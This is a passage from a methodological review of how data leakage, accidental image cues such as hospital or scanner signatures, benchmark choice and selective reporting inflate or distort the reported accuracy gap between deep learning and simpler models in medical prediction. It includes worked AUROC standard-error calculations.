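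*Applying oversampling before cross-validation will lead to high bias in radiomics* (Demircioğlu, 2024) compared oversampling before and during cross-validation on 15 public datasets of measured tumour features. Oversampling before cross-validation raised the AUROC by up to 0.34, with larger effects in datasets where one outcome was rarer. It also improved the Brier score by up to 0.18, so a good Brier score does not rule out this leak. Undersampling too early, which discards patients from the larger group, raised the AUROC by at most 0.042 because it creates no copies. Of the 34 radiomics papers from 2023 that Demircioğlu checked, five had probably oversampled too early.

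Choosing variables using all the patients, including the test patients, is another common leak. Suppose a study has 100 patients and 10,000 columns of random noise. By chance, the best column will have a correlation of about 0.4 with the outcome. If the analyst finds that column using all 100 patients, the correlation will tend to hold in the test patients because their data were used to select it. *Measuring the bias of incorrect application of feature selection* reports that this mistake raised the AUROC by up to 0.15 across ten radiomics data sets.

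This leak can also make a simple model look much better. In *Data leakage inflates prediction performance in connectome-based machine learning models*, Rosenblatt, Tejavibulya and colleagues (2024) used ridge regression, a linear regression with a penalty on large weights, to predict three traits in young people from the connections between their brain regions. Choosing the connections on all participants raised the correlation between predicted and actual attention problems from 0.01 to 0.48. The correlation rose from 0.30 to 0.47 for a reasoning test, and only from 0.80 to 0.83 for age. A leak can therefore inflate performance most when the model has almost no real ability to predict the outcome.

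### Inputs that contain the answer

Separating the training and test data perfectly does not prevent leakage if the inputs reveal the outcome. Hospitals assign diagnosis codes for billing and finalise them after discharge. A patient who arrives with unexplained abdominal pain and dies a week later may have codes for appendicitis, septic shock and cardiac arrest. A model that receives these codes as "admission data" is using information that was not available at admission.

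Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, tested how accurately models could predict death in hospital using only the diagnosis codes from the same admission. They used 422,534 admissions from MIMIC-IV, a public database from one US hospital, and 2.0% of these ended in death. The AUROC was 0.976 for logistic regression, 0.973 for XGBoost and 0.971 for a random forest. Influential codes included cardiac arrest, brain death and palliative care.

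Some of this accuracy is legitimate, because doctors already know about conditions such as diabetes when a patient arrives. MIMIC-IV does not record when each code became available, so Ramadan and colleagues could not determine how much of the accuracy came from leakage. Of 92 frequently cited studies that used MIMIC data to predict an outcome of the same admission, 37 included these codes despite a warning in the database's documentation.

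Treatments can also reveal the outcome. Chiavegatto Filho, Batista and dos Santos (2021), in *Data Leakage in Health Outcomes Prediction With Machine Learning*, criticised an XGBoost model that predicted new cases of high blood pressure. Its inputs included drugs for the condition, which patients usually take after being diagnosed.

In other studies, the inputs include the data used to define the outcome. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction*, a 2026 review, notes that many models detect kidney disease from the laboratory tests that doctors use to define it. Such a model may be useful for sorting records automatically, but its accuracy is weak evidence that it can predict the disease early. *Label leakage unmasked* (2026) describes the same problem in autism screening, where models receive the questionnaire answers used to calculate the label.

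Timing can leak information even when each input looks harmless. *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* describes studies that use each sepsis patient's record up to the onset of sepsis, but other patients' records up to discharge. Time since admission then helps reveal the outcome, as does any event that usually happens shortly before discharge, such as coming off a ventilator.

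A related problem is testing a warning system on predictions made too late to be useful. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues tested the Epic Sepsis Model, a commercial system, on 77,000 adults at a Michigan hospital. Its AUROC was 0.62 when they included predictions made until patients met the criteria for sepsis, but 0.47, no better than chance, when they excluded predictions made after doctors had recognised the condition. Michigan Engineering's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) explains that doctors already suspect sepsis by the time they order tests and treatments for it, so predictions based on those orders may only reflect that suspicion.

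### Which model gains more

Most of these studies measured how much a leak raised a model's score, not how much it changed the accuracy gap. A leak most clearly widens the gap when it reaches only the deep model, as happened with the brain slices. Pre-training can also cause this kind of leak. Wen and colleagues describe a network that first learns to separate Alzheimer's patients from healthy people, and then people with milder memory problems from healthy people. If some of the healthy people from the first task are in the test set of the second, the network has already learned to label them as healthy, an advantage that a regression fitted from scratch doesn't have.

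When the training data contain copies of test records, the model that memorises better gains more. In *A Reproducible Benchmark for Leakage-Resistant Machine Learning on Multi-Site Brain Connectivity Graphs*, Ubaida, Haider and colleagues (2026) show how strongly a network can memorise. They trained a network to detect autism from brain scans, using half of a group of 871 people. It was 30.5 percentage points more accurate on the people it had trained on than on the other half. An attacker who saw only the network's predictions could tell who had been in the training half with an AUROC of 0.710, while the network detected autism in new people with an AUROC of 0.610.

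Boosted trees and random forests can memorise training data, as deep networks can, and even a linear regression can fit its training outcomes perfectly if it has more predictors than patients. When Rosenblatt and colleagues added duplicates of 20% of their participants, their linear model's correlation for attention problems rose by 0.28. A regression with ten well-chosen variables is much less prone to memorising than one with thousands.

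The best direct measurement of how leakage affects the gap between models comes from outside medicine. Kapoor and Narayanan examined 12 papers on predicting civil war that had shared their code and data. Four of the papers claimed that complex models, such as random forests and boosted trees, clearly beat logistic regression, and Kapoor and Narayanan found leakage only in those four. Correcting the leakage reduced the complex models' lead from 0.14 to 0.01 in one paper and eliminated it in the other three.

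An input that directly encodes the outcome helps both kinds of model about equally. Logistic regression can use a code for brain death by giving it a large weight, with no need for curves or interactions. In the study by Ramadan and colleagues, regression scored 0.003 higher than XGBoost. This kind of leak can also hide a real advantage. If a network scores 0.83 and a regression 0.80 without the leak, adding discharge codes might raise both to about 0.97 and make them look equal. But if only the network receives the codes, because the regression is limited to a few vital signs, the same leak produces a large false gap.

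Leakage can even favour the simpler model. Before analysing scans from several hospitals, researchers often adjust them for differences between scanners. Ubaida and colleagues tested the effect of including scans from the test hospital when setting this adjustment. The AUROC of a random forest rose by 0.031, while that of a graph network, a deep model that treats the brain as a set of connected regions, fell by 0.002.

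Ubaida and colleagues started with a system that had a balanced accuracy of 0.999. Removing two autism questionnaires whose answers determined the label lowered it by 0.362, which was almost all of the total drop to 0.632. After every leak was removed, the graph network had an AUROC of 0.648 and a support vector machine had 0.679. The 95% interval for the difference was −0.002 to 0.065, so the simpler model may have been slightly better.

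### Leaks that barely matter

Some leaks have little effect on the results. Rosenblatt and colleagues placed members of the same family in both the training and test data, which raised the correlations by no more than 0.02 in the full data sets and by up to 0.04 among twins. Correcting for differences between hospitals across all participants at once changed the correlations by at most 0.01. Removing the effects of variables such as age and sex in the same way lowered them by up to 0.09.

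*Measuring the bias of incorrect application of feature selection* argues that scaling columns or filling in missing values using data from all patients should also have a small effect if the method ignores the outcome. Filling in missing values using the outcome could leak far more.

These averages are less reassuring for small studies. With samples of 100 people, the effect of splitting families on the reasoning test ranged from −0.34 to 0.25 between runs. A reader who spots a leak in a small study therefore cannot tell from the paper whether it raised or lowered the score, or by how much.

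### How to detect leakage

Researchers can detect most errors in splitting and processing by shuffling the outcomes among patients before any other step and then running the whole analysis. The AUROC should be about 0.5. If it is much higher, as in the random-data experiment of Vandewiele and colleagues, the analysis has leakage. Wen and colleagues ran a similar test by adding random noise to copies of a single brain scan and assigning diagnoses at random. All their methods scored 0.50, as expected without leakage.

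When labels are shuffled to test for leakage, all images from one patient must receive the same random label. If two slices of one brain receive different labels, memorising the first does not help the model predict the second, so the test misses the leak. Tampu and colleagues tried random labels on the retinal data with 92% overlap and got a p-value of 0.071, which is suggestive but not conclusive. It is more direct to compare patient identifiers across the training and test sets, and to search for identical images where identifiers are missing.

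Readers can sometimes detect oversampling from the published scores. With 38 preterm recordings, a model's sensitivity (the share of them it detects) must be a multiple of 1/38, such as 36/38 (0.95) or 37/38 (0.97), so 0.96 is impossible. If oversampling has increased the 38 recordings to 262, 0.96 becomes possible, because 252/262 rounds to it. *Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems* (2023) turns this idea into formal tests and applies them to the preterm birth studies. When a paper averages its results over several test groups, the tests must consider every way of dividing the patients among those groups.

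None of these checks detects an input that contains the answer. Shuffling the outcomes breaks the link between a brain death code and death, so the leak disappears during the test. External validation can miss it too, because staff at another hospital also enter the codes after the event. Researchers instead have to set the time of prediction and check when each input became available. Ramadan and colleagues recommend using the time at which the hospital's system stored each entry. Even the flags that mark a condition as present on admission are unsafe, because staff add them after assigning the codes.

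A check for leakage can start with the most influential variables, especially any whose removal from both models causes a large drop in AUROC. Comparing accuracy at different times before the outcome can also help. *Generalization, Cross-ICU Transfer, and Explainability of a Mortality and Time-to-Discharge Framework* (2026) reports that its model predicted death much better in the last 48 hours of a stay than over the whole stay. Such a rise may be genuine, since dying patients usually get visibly worse, but it can also come from treatments and notes that reflect what doctors already know. Running the model on live records, without showing doctors its predictions, removes most of the doubt because later entries do not yet exist.

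Readers can rarely detect leakage from a paper's text alone. Kapoor and Narayanan could not have found any of the four errors they identified in civil war studies that way. They propose that researchers fill in a form explaining why the test data are separate from the training data, why each input is legitimate, and why the test patients represent the population the claim is about. Reviewers would still need the code and data to verify the answers. With both, they can remove the leakage, retrain the deep model and the simpler one, and measure how much of the accuracy gap remains.

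## Choice of data set and accidental cues

Changing the patients or the prediction task can change the size of the accuracy gap between two models, and sometimes which model is more accurate, even when there is no data leakage and both models are developed with equal care. Some data sets suit one type of model better. In others, accidental cues separate sick from healthy patients, and a network may learn those cues instead of signs of the disease.

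### Data that favour one type of model

Data sets in which many patients have the outcome tend to favour networks trained from scratch, while small data sets favour TabPFN. Rare outcomes favour regression and, in health records, pre-trained models. Yes-or-no columns contain fewer patterns for a flexible model to find. In the study by John and colleagues, simpler models held up better at new hospitals.

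Even if both comparisons are fair, a team with millions of patients, continuous laboratory values and a single source of data is more likely than a team with 500 patients, yes-or-no variables and data from several hospitals to report that deep learning is more accurate than simpler models.

### Progress on the MIMIC data

Many researchers test their models on the same few public data sets. The best known are the MIMIC databases, which hold intensive care and other records from a single hospital in Boston. In *Evaluating Progress on Machine Learning for Longitudinal Electronic Healthcare Data*, Bellamy, Beam and Celi (2020) checked whether models had improved on a MIMIC-III benchmark with a fixed test set and four defined tasks. About 190 papers had cited the benchmark since 2017, but only 19 had used exactly the same set-up. Others had changed the split, the patients or the outcome, so their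 results cannot be compared directly.

For each task, Bellamy and colleagues took the best model from each paper and fitted a line to the results over time. None of the four slopes differed significantly from zero. They also averaged the published results for each type of model, including the LSTM, a network that reads measurements in order and carries a summary forward:

| Task | Measure | Logistic regression | LSTM |
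|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital, from the first 48 hours | AUROC | 0.834 | 0.850 |
| Death within 24 hours, predicted every hour | AUROC | 0.870 | 0.898 |
| Disease groups | AUROC | 0.738 | 0.770 |
| Length of stay | kappa (agreement beyond chance) | 0.385 | 0.439 |

The LSTM led on all four tasks, although its leads for death in hospital and length of stay were not significant. Bellamy and colleagues therefore undersell the networks when they conclude that deep learning did no better than traditional methods in most cases. Their finding that newer networks did not improve on older ones is more important, but it rests on few papers, and only three of the 19 covered length of stay. The models may also have been close to the best achievable performance on some tasks. Bellamy and colleagues point out that deaths in intensive care depend partly on the decisions of doctors and families,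 which no algorithm can infer from blood pressure.

In *Rethinking How We Evaluate Methodological Progress in Health AI*, Pollet and McDermott (2026) ran a newer test on two databases, MIMIC-IV and NWICU (from Northwestern in the United States). They rebuilt 12 methods and tested them on ten clinical tasks in each database, covering outcomes such as death and organ failure. They also added ten random tasks, in which the methods had to predict whether a randomly chosen code would appear in the record within a randomly chosen period.

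XGBoost had the highest average AUROC for both kinds of task on both databases. It used a table that summarised every code over several time windows, with 6.0 million columns for MIMIC-IV and 1.1 million for NWICU. A transformer pre-trained to predict the next event was usually second. XGBoost with a small set of hand-picked variables did much worse than either, so a team that used it as the baseline would have reported a clear win for deep learning. Logistic regression on the full table was always among the three worst methods, despite its good results on smaller tables.

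McDermott helped to develop both the winning method and the transformer. This could have favoured them over the other methods, but it does not explain why the trees beat the transformer.

The average ranking was fairly stable. When Pollet and McDermott compared any two combinations of database and task type, 76% to 92% of the pairs of methods came out in the same order. But on single clinical tasks, about one in six comparisons (15.2% on MIMIC-IV and 16.7% on NWICU) went against the average order. That rate includes pairs of methods that were far apart, so reversals are probably more common between closely matched methods. Testing one outcome on one database can therefore easily lead researchers to the wrong conclusion about which method is better.

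Chance explains some of these reversals. A clinical task could have as few as 40 cases in its smaller group, while a random task had at least 150. Only 8.3% and 10.9% of comparisons reversed on the random tasks. But the same clinical question tended to produce similar rankings on both databases, which suggests that some questions suit some methods better than others. Both databases come from American critical care, so the stable average may not extend to general practice or other countries.

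### How the task can make prediction easier

The moment of prediction determines which data a model can use and which patients it covers. A model that uses the first 48 hours of a stay cannot help patients who die on the first day. How far ahead a model must predict can also determine which network performs better. In Pollet and McDermott's random tasks on NWICU, MOTOR, which was trained to predict when events occur, improved relative to the next-event transformer as the prediction period grew longer (rank correlation 0.80). The trend on MIMIC-IV was in the same direction but was not significant.

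Leaving out difficult patients makes any model look better. An AUROC is an average over the patients without the disease, so it depends on who they are. In this invented example, two models look for pneumonia in people who are either healthy or have another lung disease:

| | Network | Regression | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC against healthy people | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.03 |
| AUROC against other lung diseases | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
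| Test in which 80% of the others are healthy | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.04 |
| Test in which 20% of the others are healthy | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.09 |

The easier test raises both scores but halves the network's measured advantage. If the network were better only at recognising healthy people, the easier test would exaggerate its advantage instead.

*Accurate and intelligent diagnosis of pediatric pneumonia using X-ray images* compares four networks that classified children's X-rays as normal, bacterial pneumonia or viral pneumonia, first on a public data set and then on one from a hospital that had confirmed each diagnosis with laboratory tests, imaging and symptoms. The average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was up to 0.19 lower on the hospital's data. The same network performed best on both data sets. Stricter diagnoses could explain the lower scores, but so could differences between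 the hospitals that supplied the images.

Researchers also often test on similar numbers of sick and healthy patients. *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate* (Roberts, Driggs and colleagues, 2020) reviewed models that use chest images to diagnose covid-19 or predict its course. Of the 32 diagnostic models whose test sets it examined, only six had an imbalanced test set. An even mix inflates precision, though not the AUROC if researchers pick the healthy patients at random. A test that detects 90% of sick patients and clears 90% of healthy ones has a precision of 90% when half of the patients are sick, but only 8% when 1% are sick.

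### A pneumonia network that learned the hospital

A shortcut is a cue that goes with the label in one data set but has no stable link to the disease. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, showed how a network can come to depend on one. They combined 42,396 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York with 112,120 from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The shortcut arose in these steps:

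1. Radiologists' reports indicated pneumonia in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images but only 1.2% of the NIH images.
2. The images also differed in ways unrelated to disease, such as the metal markers that technicians place beside the patient to show left and right.
3. Raising the predicted risk for every image that looked like Mount Sinai's greatly reduced the network's errors in training.
4. The test patients came from the same two hospitals, so the trick worked on them too.

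A network trained to identify the hospital an image came from was correct for more than 99.9% of the test images from both sources. Most regions of an image were enough to identify the hospital, even without the markers.

Knowing the hospital and nothing else gave an AUROC of 0.861. The image counts explain why. About 91% of the pneumonia images came from Mount Sinai and 80% of the others from NIH, and the average of these two shares is about 0.86. The pneumonia network had an AUROC of 0.931 on the combined test set, but only 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within NIH. Sorting the pairs of images by hospital shows how the combined figure can be so much higher:

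| Source of image with pneumonia | Source of image without | Share of pairs | Correctly ranked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai | NIH | 73% | nearly all |
| Mount Sinai | Mount Sinai | 18% | 80.5% |
| NIH | NIH | 7% | 73.3% |
| NIH | Mount Sinai | 2% | few |

The first and last entries in the right-hand column are inferred, because the four rows add up to 0.93 only if the network ranked nearly all pairs of the first kind correctly and few of the last kind.

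The network's AUROC fell from 0.931 to 0.815 at a third source, in Indiana. Networks trained on one hospital alone scored only 0.725 and 0.756 there, so the fall means that the 0.931 was too high to begin with, not that combining the hospitals had damaged the network.

Zech and colleagues then tested the cause directly. They built five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with pneumonia in 5% of patients overall. Only the split of the cases between the hospitals varied:

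| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUROC, same two hospitals | AUROC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

Making the hospital predictive of pneumonia raised the internal AUROC by up to 0.16 but did not raise it on the Indiana images. It is less certain whether the network became worse there, because only 39 of those images showed pneumonia and the confidence intervals are wide. The study did not include a simpler model. But a regression on blood tests cannot use a metal marker in an image, so comparing the two on such data could make much of the 0.16 look like an advantage of deep learning.

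### Covid-19 and the extreme case

Early in the pandemic, researchers often had to take covid-19 X-rays from one source and all other X-rays from another, so the source predicted the diagnosis perfectly. *Deep Learning Models May Spuriously Classify Covid-19 from X-ray Images* (2021) explains that many widely used covid-19 images came from PDF files of published papers, at reduced resolution and after unknown processing. Some studies also used X-rays of children as the healthy group. In AuntMinnie's *Frankenstein datasets, other flaws hamper COVID-19 AI studies*, Roberts says that such a model was useful only for telling children from adults.

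DeGrave, Janizek and Lee at the University of Washington rebuilt this kind of data set, trained several networks on it and tested them on images from other hospitals. According to their computer science department (Allen School, 2021), accuracy stayed high on images from the original sources but fell by half on images from the new ones. The AUROC itself cannot have halved, because half of even a perfect AUROC is 0.5, which is no better than chance. If the networks lost half of their advantage over guessing, an AUROC of 0.99 would have fallen to about 0.75. Maps of the influential parts of each image highlighted text markers, image corners and the patient's position, as well as the lungs.

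The review by Roberts and colleagues suggests that such problems were widespread. They found 415 relevant papers from the first nine months of 2020 and examined the 61 that passed a check of quality and documentation (the journal version counts 62). They judged none of the models potentially useful in the clinic. In 45 of the 61 studies, the choice of patients carried a high risk of bias, and 47 had only internal validation. One study's "external" data set contained the training images.

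The networks may still have learned something about covid-19. In *Impact of lung segmentation on the diagnosis and explanation of COVID-19* (2020), a network trained on covid-19 images from one database could recognise the disease in others, though less well. Results were more modest when researchers later took all their images from one institution. *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* (Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues, 2024) reports an AUROC of 0.76 for a network of this kind.

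Cropping the images does not remove all cues to their source data set. *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging* (2025) blacked out everything except the heart, the lungs and the large vessels near them, and a network still identified the source with 98.96% accuracy.

### Photoacoustic imaging and the machine's signature

Even two machines of the same model can leave different traces in their images. Photoacoustic imaging sends laser pulses into the body and records the sound waves that tissue gives off as it absorbs the light. In *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026) examined calf images from 142 healthy people and 153 patients with narrowed leg arteries, taken on two photoacoustic machines of the same model. A network identified the machine with an AUROC of 1.0, even after the researchers had corrected the known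 faults of each device. With only a patch of 3 by 3 millimetres, the AUROC was still 0.98. Recognising the disease was much harder, with an AUROC of about 0.77.

The researchers then chose training patients so that the link between disease and machine varied in strength. They measured this link with the phi coefficient, which is 0 for no link and 1 or −1 for a perfect one. When the two groups are the same size, a phi of 0.5 means that 75% of the patients with the disease used one machine and 75% of the healthy people used the other.

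A network trained with a link of this strength did well on test patients with the same link, but its AUROC fell steadily as the link weakened and then reversed. It tended to classify people scanned on one machine as sick and those scanned on the other as healthy, and the share of healthy people it classified correctly differed by 50 percentage points between machines. Some bias appeared even at a strength of 0.25, where the split is only 62.5% to 37.5%. A network trained without the link gave stable results.

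The experiment shows that a network will identify the machine instead of the disease when the two are linked in the training data. It does not show that a diagnostic tool in use has done so, because Bender and colleagues created the link for the experiment. In the full group, each machine had scanned similar numbers of healthy and sick people. The two machines were different versions of the same model, which may have made them easier to tell apart.

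### Why images are more exposed than named variables

An analyst who fits a regression to ten variables chooses the model's inputs. If "hospital" is not one of them, the model cannot use it directly, and if it is, anyone can read its weight. An image contains traces of the scanner, the processing software and the technician's habits as well as information about the patient, and the analyst cannot remove those traces by deleting a column. Roberts and colleagues rated the inputs of 19 studies at low risk of bias because researchers had defined the image features in advance. They could not judge the risk for the 38 studies in which a network had learned the features.

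Models that use named variables can also rely on shortcuts. The average patient age was 63 at Mount Sinai and 47 at NIH. If ages are normally distributed, age alone separates the two hospitals with an AUROC of about 0.76, so a regression that includes age would pick up part of the same cue. In a data set where the healthy group is children, age would separate the groups almost perfectly.

Count features can also carry accidental cues, because hospitals differ in how readily their staff order tests. A regression is easy to check only when it is small, and no one can inspect six million columns one by one.

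### What external validation catches and misses

Testing a model at another hospital exposes a shortcut that exists only at the original one. But accuracy may also fall for reasons unrelated to shortcuts, and the test does not identify the cause. Even when Shenouda and colleagues tested their network on a second set of patients from the same institution, its AUROC dropped from 0.76 to 0.67.

Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, found much larger falls when they trained seven networks on each of four public X-ray collections and tested them on the others. One network trained on the Spanish PadChest images had an AUROC of 0.944 on that collection, but 0.814, 0.646 and 0.578 on the three American ones. Learned cues are a plausible cause, since a network could identify which collection an image came from almost perfectly.

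Results close to chance are unusual, however, and should be interpreted cautiously. The scores of Zech and colleagues' single-hospital networks fell by at most 0.085 when tested elsewhere. In Rafferty and Rajan's study, seven networks trained on the same American collection scored from 0.543 to 0.880 on PadChest. This spread suggests that details of training or image preparation also mattered. The labels are another possible cause, because software had extracted most of them from written reports and two radiologists often disagreed with them.

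A cue that exists at both hospitals does not lower accuracy in external validation. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, and Zech and colleagues warn that a network may learn to find the tube. Suppose 80 of every 100 X-rays with a collapsed lung show a tube, at both hospitals. A network that detects all 80 but only 5 of the 20 without one has a sensitivity of 85% in both internal and external validation. Among patients who have not yet been treated, its sensitivity is 25%.

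Portable scanners can create the same problem, because hospitals everywhere use them for patients too ill to walk to the radiology department. Restricting a study to one hospital does not help either. Within Mount Sinai, a network could tell every portable X-ray taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department. Pneumonia was present in 41.1% of the ward images and 32.8% of the emergency department images.

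Researchers can detect a shared cue only if they suspect it and test for it, for example by measuring accuracy separately in patients without a chest tube or within each type of scanner. They can also compare models within these groups. If a network's lead over a regression disappears among patients scanned on the same machine in the same department, the lead probably came from the cue.

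## Chance differences and selective reporting

Two equally good models will rarely get the same AUROC, because any test covers a limited number of patients. These chance differences favour each model about equally often, so they tend to cancel out if researchers report every comparison. If researchers report mainly the comparisons that a deep network wins, part of the published accuracy gap will be due to chance.

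### The standard error of an AUROC

The standard error is the typical size of a chance error. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, gave a formula for the standard error of an AUROC of $A$, measured on $n_1$ patients with the outcome and $n_0$ without it:

$$SE(A) = \sqrt{\frac{A(1-A) + (n_1-1)(Q_1-A^2) + (n_0-1)(Q_2-A^2)}{n_1 n_0}}$$

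$Q_1$ is the probability that two random patients with the outcome both have a higher predicted risk than one random patient without it. $Q_2$ is the probability that one random patient with the outcome has a higher predicted risk than two random patients without it. Hanley and McNeil showed that both can usually be approximated from the AUROC alone:

$$Q_1 = \frac{A}{2-A}, \qquad Q_2 = \frac{2A^2}{1+A}$$

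Suppose 50 patients in a test set died, 450 survived, and the model's AUROC is 0.80. Then $Q_1$ is 0.667 and $Q_2$ is 0.711, which gives

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{0.16 + 1.31 + 31.93}{22{,}500}} \approx 0.039$$

The 95% interval extends about 0.075 either side of the estimate, from 0.725 to 0.875.

The small number of deaths causes most of this uncertainty. Another 450 survivors would reduce the standard error only from 0.0385 to 0.0381, while another 50 deaths would reduce it to 0.028. Even a test set with thousands of patients can therefore give an uncertain AUROC if few of them had the outcome.

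### Comparing two models on the same patients

If a test set happens to include several patients who died unexpectedly, both models will score lower. Their chance errors are therefore correlated, and part of the error disappears when one AUROC is subtracted from the other. *A method of comparing the areas under receiver operating characteristic curves* (1983) uses this correlation, $r$, to reduce the standard error of the difference:

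$$SE_{\text{gap}} = \sqrt{SE_1^2 + SE_2^2 - 2r\,SE_1SE_2}$$

If both models have a standard error of 0.0385 and $r$ is 0.8, the standard error of the gap is 0.024, compared with 0.054 if the models were tested on different patients. Even with the same patients, an observed gap of 0.02 has a 95% interval from −0.028 to 0.068, so it cannot be distinguished from zero. An 80% chance of detecting a real gap of 0.02 would take nearly 12 times as many patients, or about 580 deaths and 5,200 survivors.

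A paired test accounts for the correlation. In one common version, the paired bootstrap, a computer draws many random samples of patients from the test set, allowing repeats within a sample, and calculates both AUROCs on each sample. The spread of the differences between the two AUROCs shows how uncertain the gap is.

Two models' separate intervals can overlap even when the gap between the models is significant, so comparing the intervals cannot replace testing the gap. In the liver failure study by Chen and colleagues, the approximate intervals for the network and the regression overlapped. The gap of 0.133 would still be significant if the correlation between the two estimates were above about 0.4, but the paper does not report it.

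A paired test on a single test set treats both trained models as fixed. It can show that one particular network ranks patients like those in the test set better than one particular regression, but not that the network would still do better if it were retrained on other patients or from different starting weights.

### Choosing the best of ten variants

Suppose a team tries ten versions of a network, all exactly as good as the baseline, and reports the one with the highest AUROC on the test patients. Each version's measured AUROC is the true value plus an error shared by all the models and an error of its own. With a correlation of 0.8, the model's own error accounts for a fifth of the variance. The largest of ten random draws from a standard bell curve is 1.54 on average, so the best version's expected lead over the single baseline is

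$$1.54 \times 0.0385 \times \sqrt{1-0.8} \approx 0.027$$

The more versions the team tries, the larger the false lead:

| Equally good versions tried | Average lead of the best one |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.010 |
| 5 | 0.020 |
| 10 | 0.027 |
| 20 | 0.032 |
| 100 | 0.043 |

An ordinary paired test does not correct for this selection. With ten versions, the best one would appear significantly better than the baseline about 14% of the time, instead of the intended 2.5%.

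These figures assume that the errors are normally distributed and independent apart from the shared part. Versions of the same network often make similar mistakes, which reduces the effect. If their errors had a pairwise correlation of 0.95, the best of ten would lead by 0.013 on average. If some versions really are better than others, part of the best one's lead is real.

The bias disappears if the team chooses the version on tuning patients and then tests it once on new patients. Giving the baseline ten equally varied attempts would also remove the false lead, on average, which is another reason unequal tuning effort matters.

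A team can also select a lucky result by accident, even if it hasn't tried many versions of its model. In *Machine learning for medical imaging* (2022), Varoquaux and Cheplygina point out that researchers often reuse the same data sets, so some algorithm will eventually do well on them by chance. *Comparative performances of machine learning algorithms in radiomics and impacting factors* warns that testing many combinations of feature selection and prediction methods on one data set increases the risk of false discoveries.

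### Random seeds and data splits

A random seed is the number that starts a computer's random number generator, and in deep learning it determines the network's starting weights and the order of the training examples. *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* (2021), a study of image recognition, found that accuracy usually varied little between seeds, but that it was surprisingly easy to find one that did much better or worse than average. A team that tries many seeds and reports only the best result is choosing among many variants of its model, which can exaggerate the model's accuracy.

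Changing the random seed can alter a model's predictions for individual patients even when its overall score barely changes. Lopez-Martinez, Yakubovich and colleagues (2022) found this by repeatedly training the same models on the same health records (*Instability in clinical risk stratification models using deep learning*).

Miller and Blume (2026), in *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, measured the effect by training each model 100 times on simulated patients. The figures below are for patients with a true risk of 40% to 50% and models trained on 500 patients. Each figure is the width, in percentage points, of the range that contains the middle 95% of a patient's predicted risks.

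| Model | New training patients each time | Same patients, new seed |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 26 | 0 |
| Logistic regression with curves and interactions | 41 | 0 |
| Network with one hidden layer | 39 | 11 |
| Network with two hidden layers | 49 | 14 |

Logistic regression does not vary between seeds here because its standard training method always finds the same weights. In this group, the networks' predictions varied less than a third as much between seeds as they did with new training patients, although Miller and Blume describe the two amounts as comparable. The more flexible regression varied about as much as the smaller network when the training patients changed, so this sensitivity to the training patients is not specific to deep learning. In real data on deaths after a heart attack, the networks' predictions again varied more than those of logistic regression, although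 the models performed similarly overall.

*Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues, 2021) compared the sources of variation in five deep learning tasks involving images, text and protein fragments. Changing which examples were used for training and testing caused the most variance. Changing the starting weights generally caused less than half as much, and repeating the search for good settings caused about as much as changing the starting weights. The combined variation was about as large as typical published improvements.

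Many teams train a network with several seeds and average the scores, but this removes only some of the uncertainty. If each score has variance $V$ and the scores have an average correlation of $\rho$, the variance of the average over $k$ runs is

$$\frac{V}{k} + \frac{k-1}{k}\rho V$$

When the correlation between runs is 0.5, averaging 100 runs gives a variance of $0.505V$, slightly worse than the $0.5V$ from two independent runs. In the experiments by Bouthillier and colleagues, runs that changed only the starting weights never gave a more precise estimate than about two repeats of the whole process. Runs that changed the data split and everything else except the settings gave an estimate as precise as 2 to 100 repeats, depending on the task.

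They recommend training both methods on many different splits and counting the splits on which one beats the other. They suggest calling a method better if it wins on about 75% of splits and the confidence interval for that share excludes 50%. In simulations with 50 splits, this rule missed about 30% of meaningful improvements and gave a false positive about 5% of the time. Comparing single runs missed about 75% of meaningful improvements and gave a false positive about 10% of the time.

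### The limits of repeated cross-validation

Repeated cross-validation is a practical way to reduce the influence of one lucky split. Researchers run cross-validation several times, dividing the patients into ten new groups each time.

The results are not independent, though, because each round reuses the same patients. Ten rounds of tenfold cross-validation give 100 differences between two models, and a simple test divides their variance by 100. A common correction multiplies the variance by 1/100 + 1/9 instead, where 1/9 is the ratio of test to training patients. This makes the standard error about 3.5 times larger. Without a correction, a team could make almost any small difference look significant by adding more rounds.

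More rounds also cannot make up for having too few patients. *Cross-validation failure* (2017) gives a median sample size of 89 for 642 brain imaging studies. Accuracy measured on 100 independent people has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points at best, and the errors of cross-validation on real brain scans were larger.

### Claims of better performance in medical imaging

Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues (2025), in *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?*, examined how often chance could explain one method's published lead over another. They reviewed 347 papers from the 2023 meeting of MICCAI, a leading conference on medical image computing. More than 80% of the papers claimed that their method was the best. For each paper with enough data, the researchers calculated the probability that the second-ranked method was at least as good as the first.

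The calculation depends on how often both methods are right about the same image. Suppose method A is right on 400 of 500 images, method B on 395, and both on 335. A alone is right on 65 images and B alone on 60. With no prior preference for either method, the probability that B is at least as good is about 33%. But if A is right on every image that B gets right, plus five more, the probability is below 2%.

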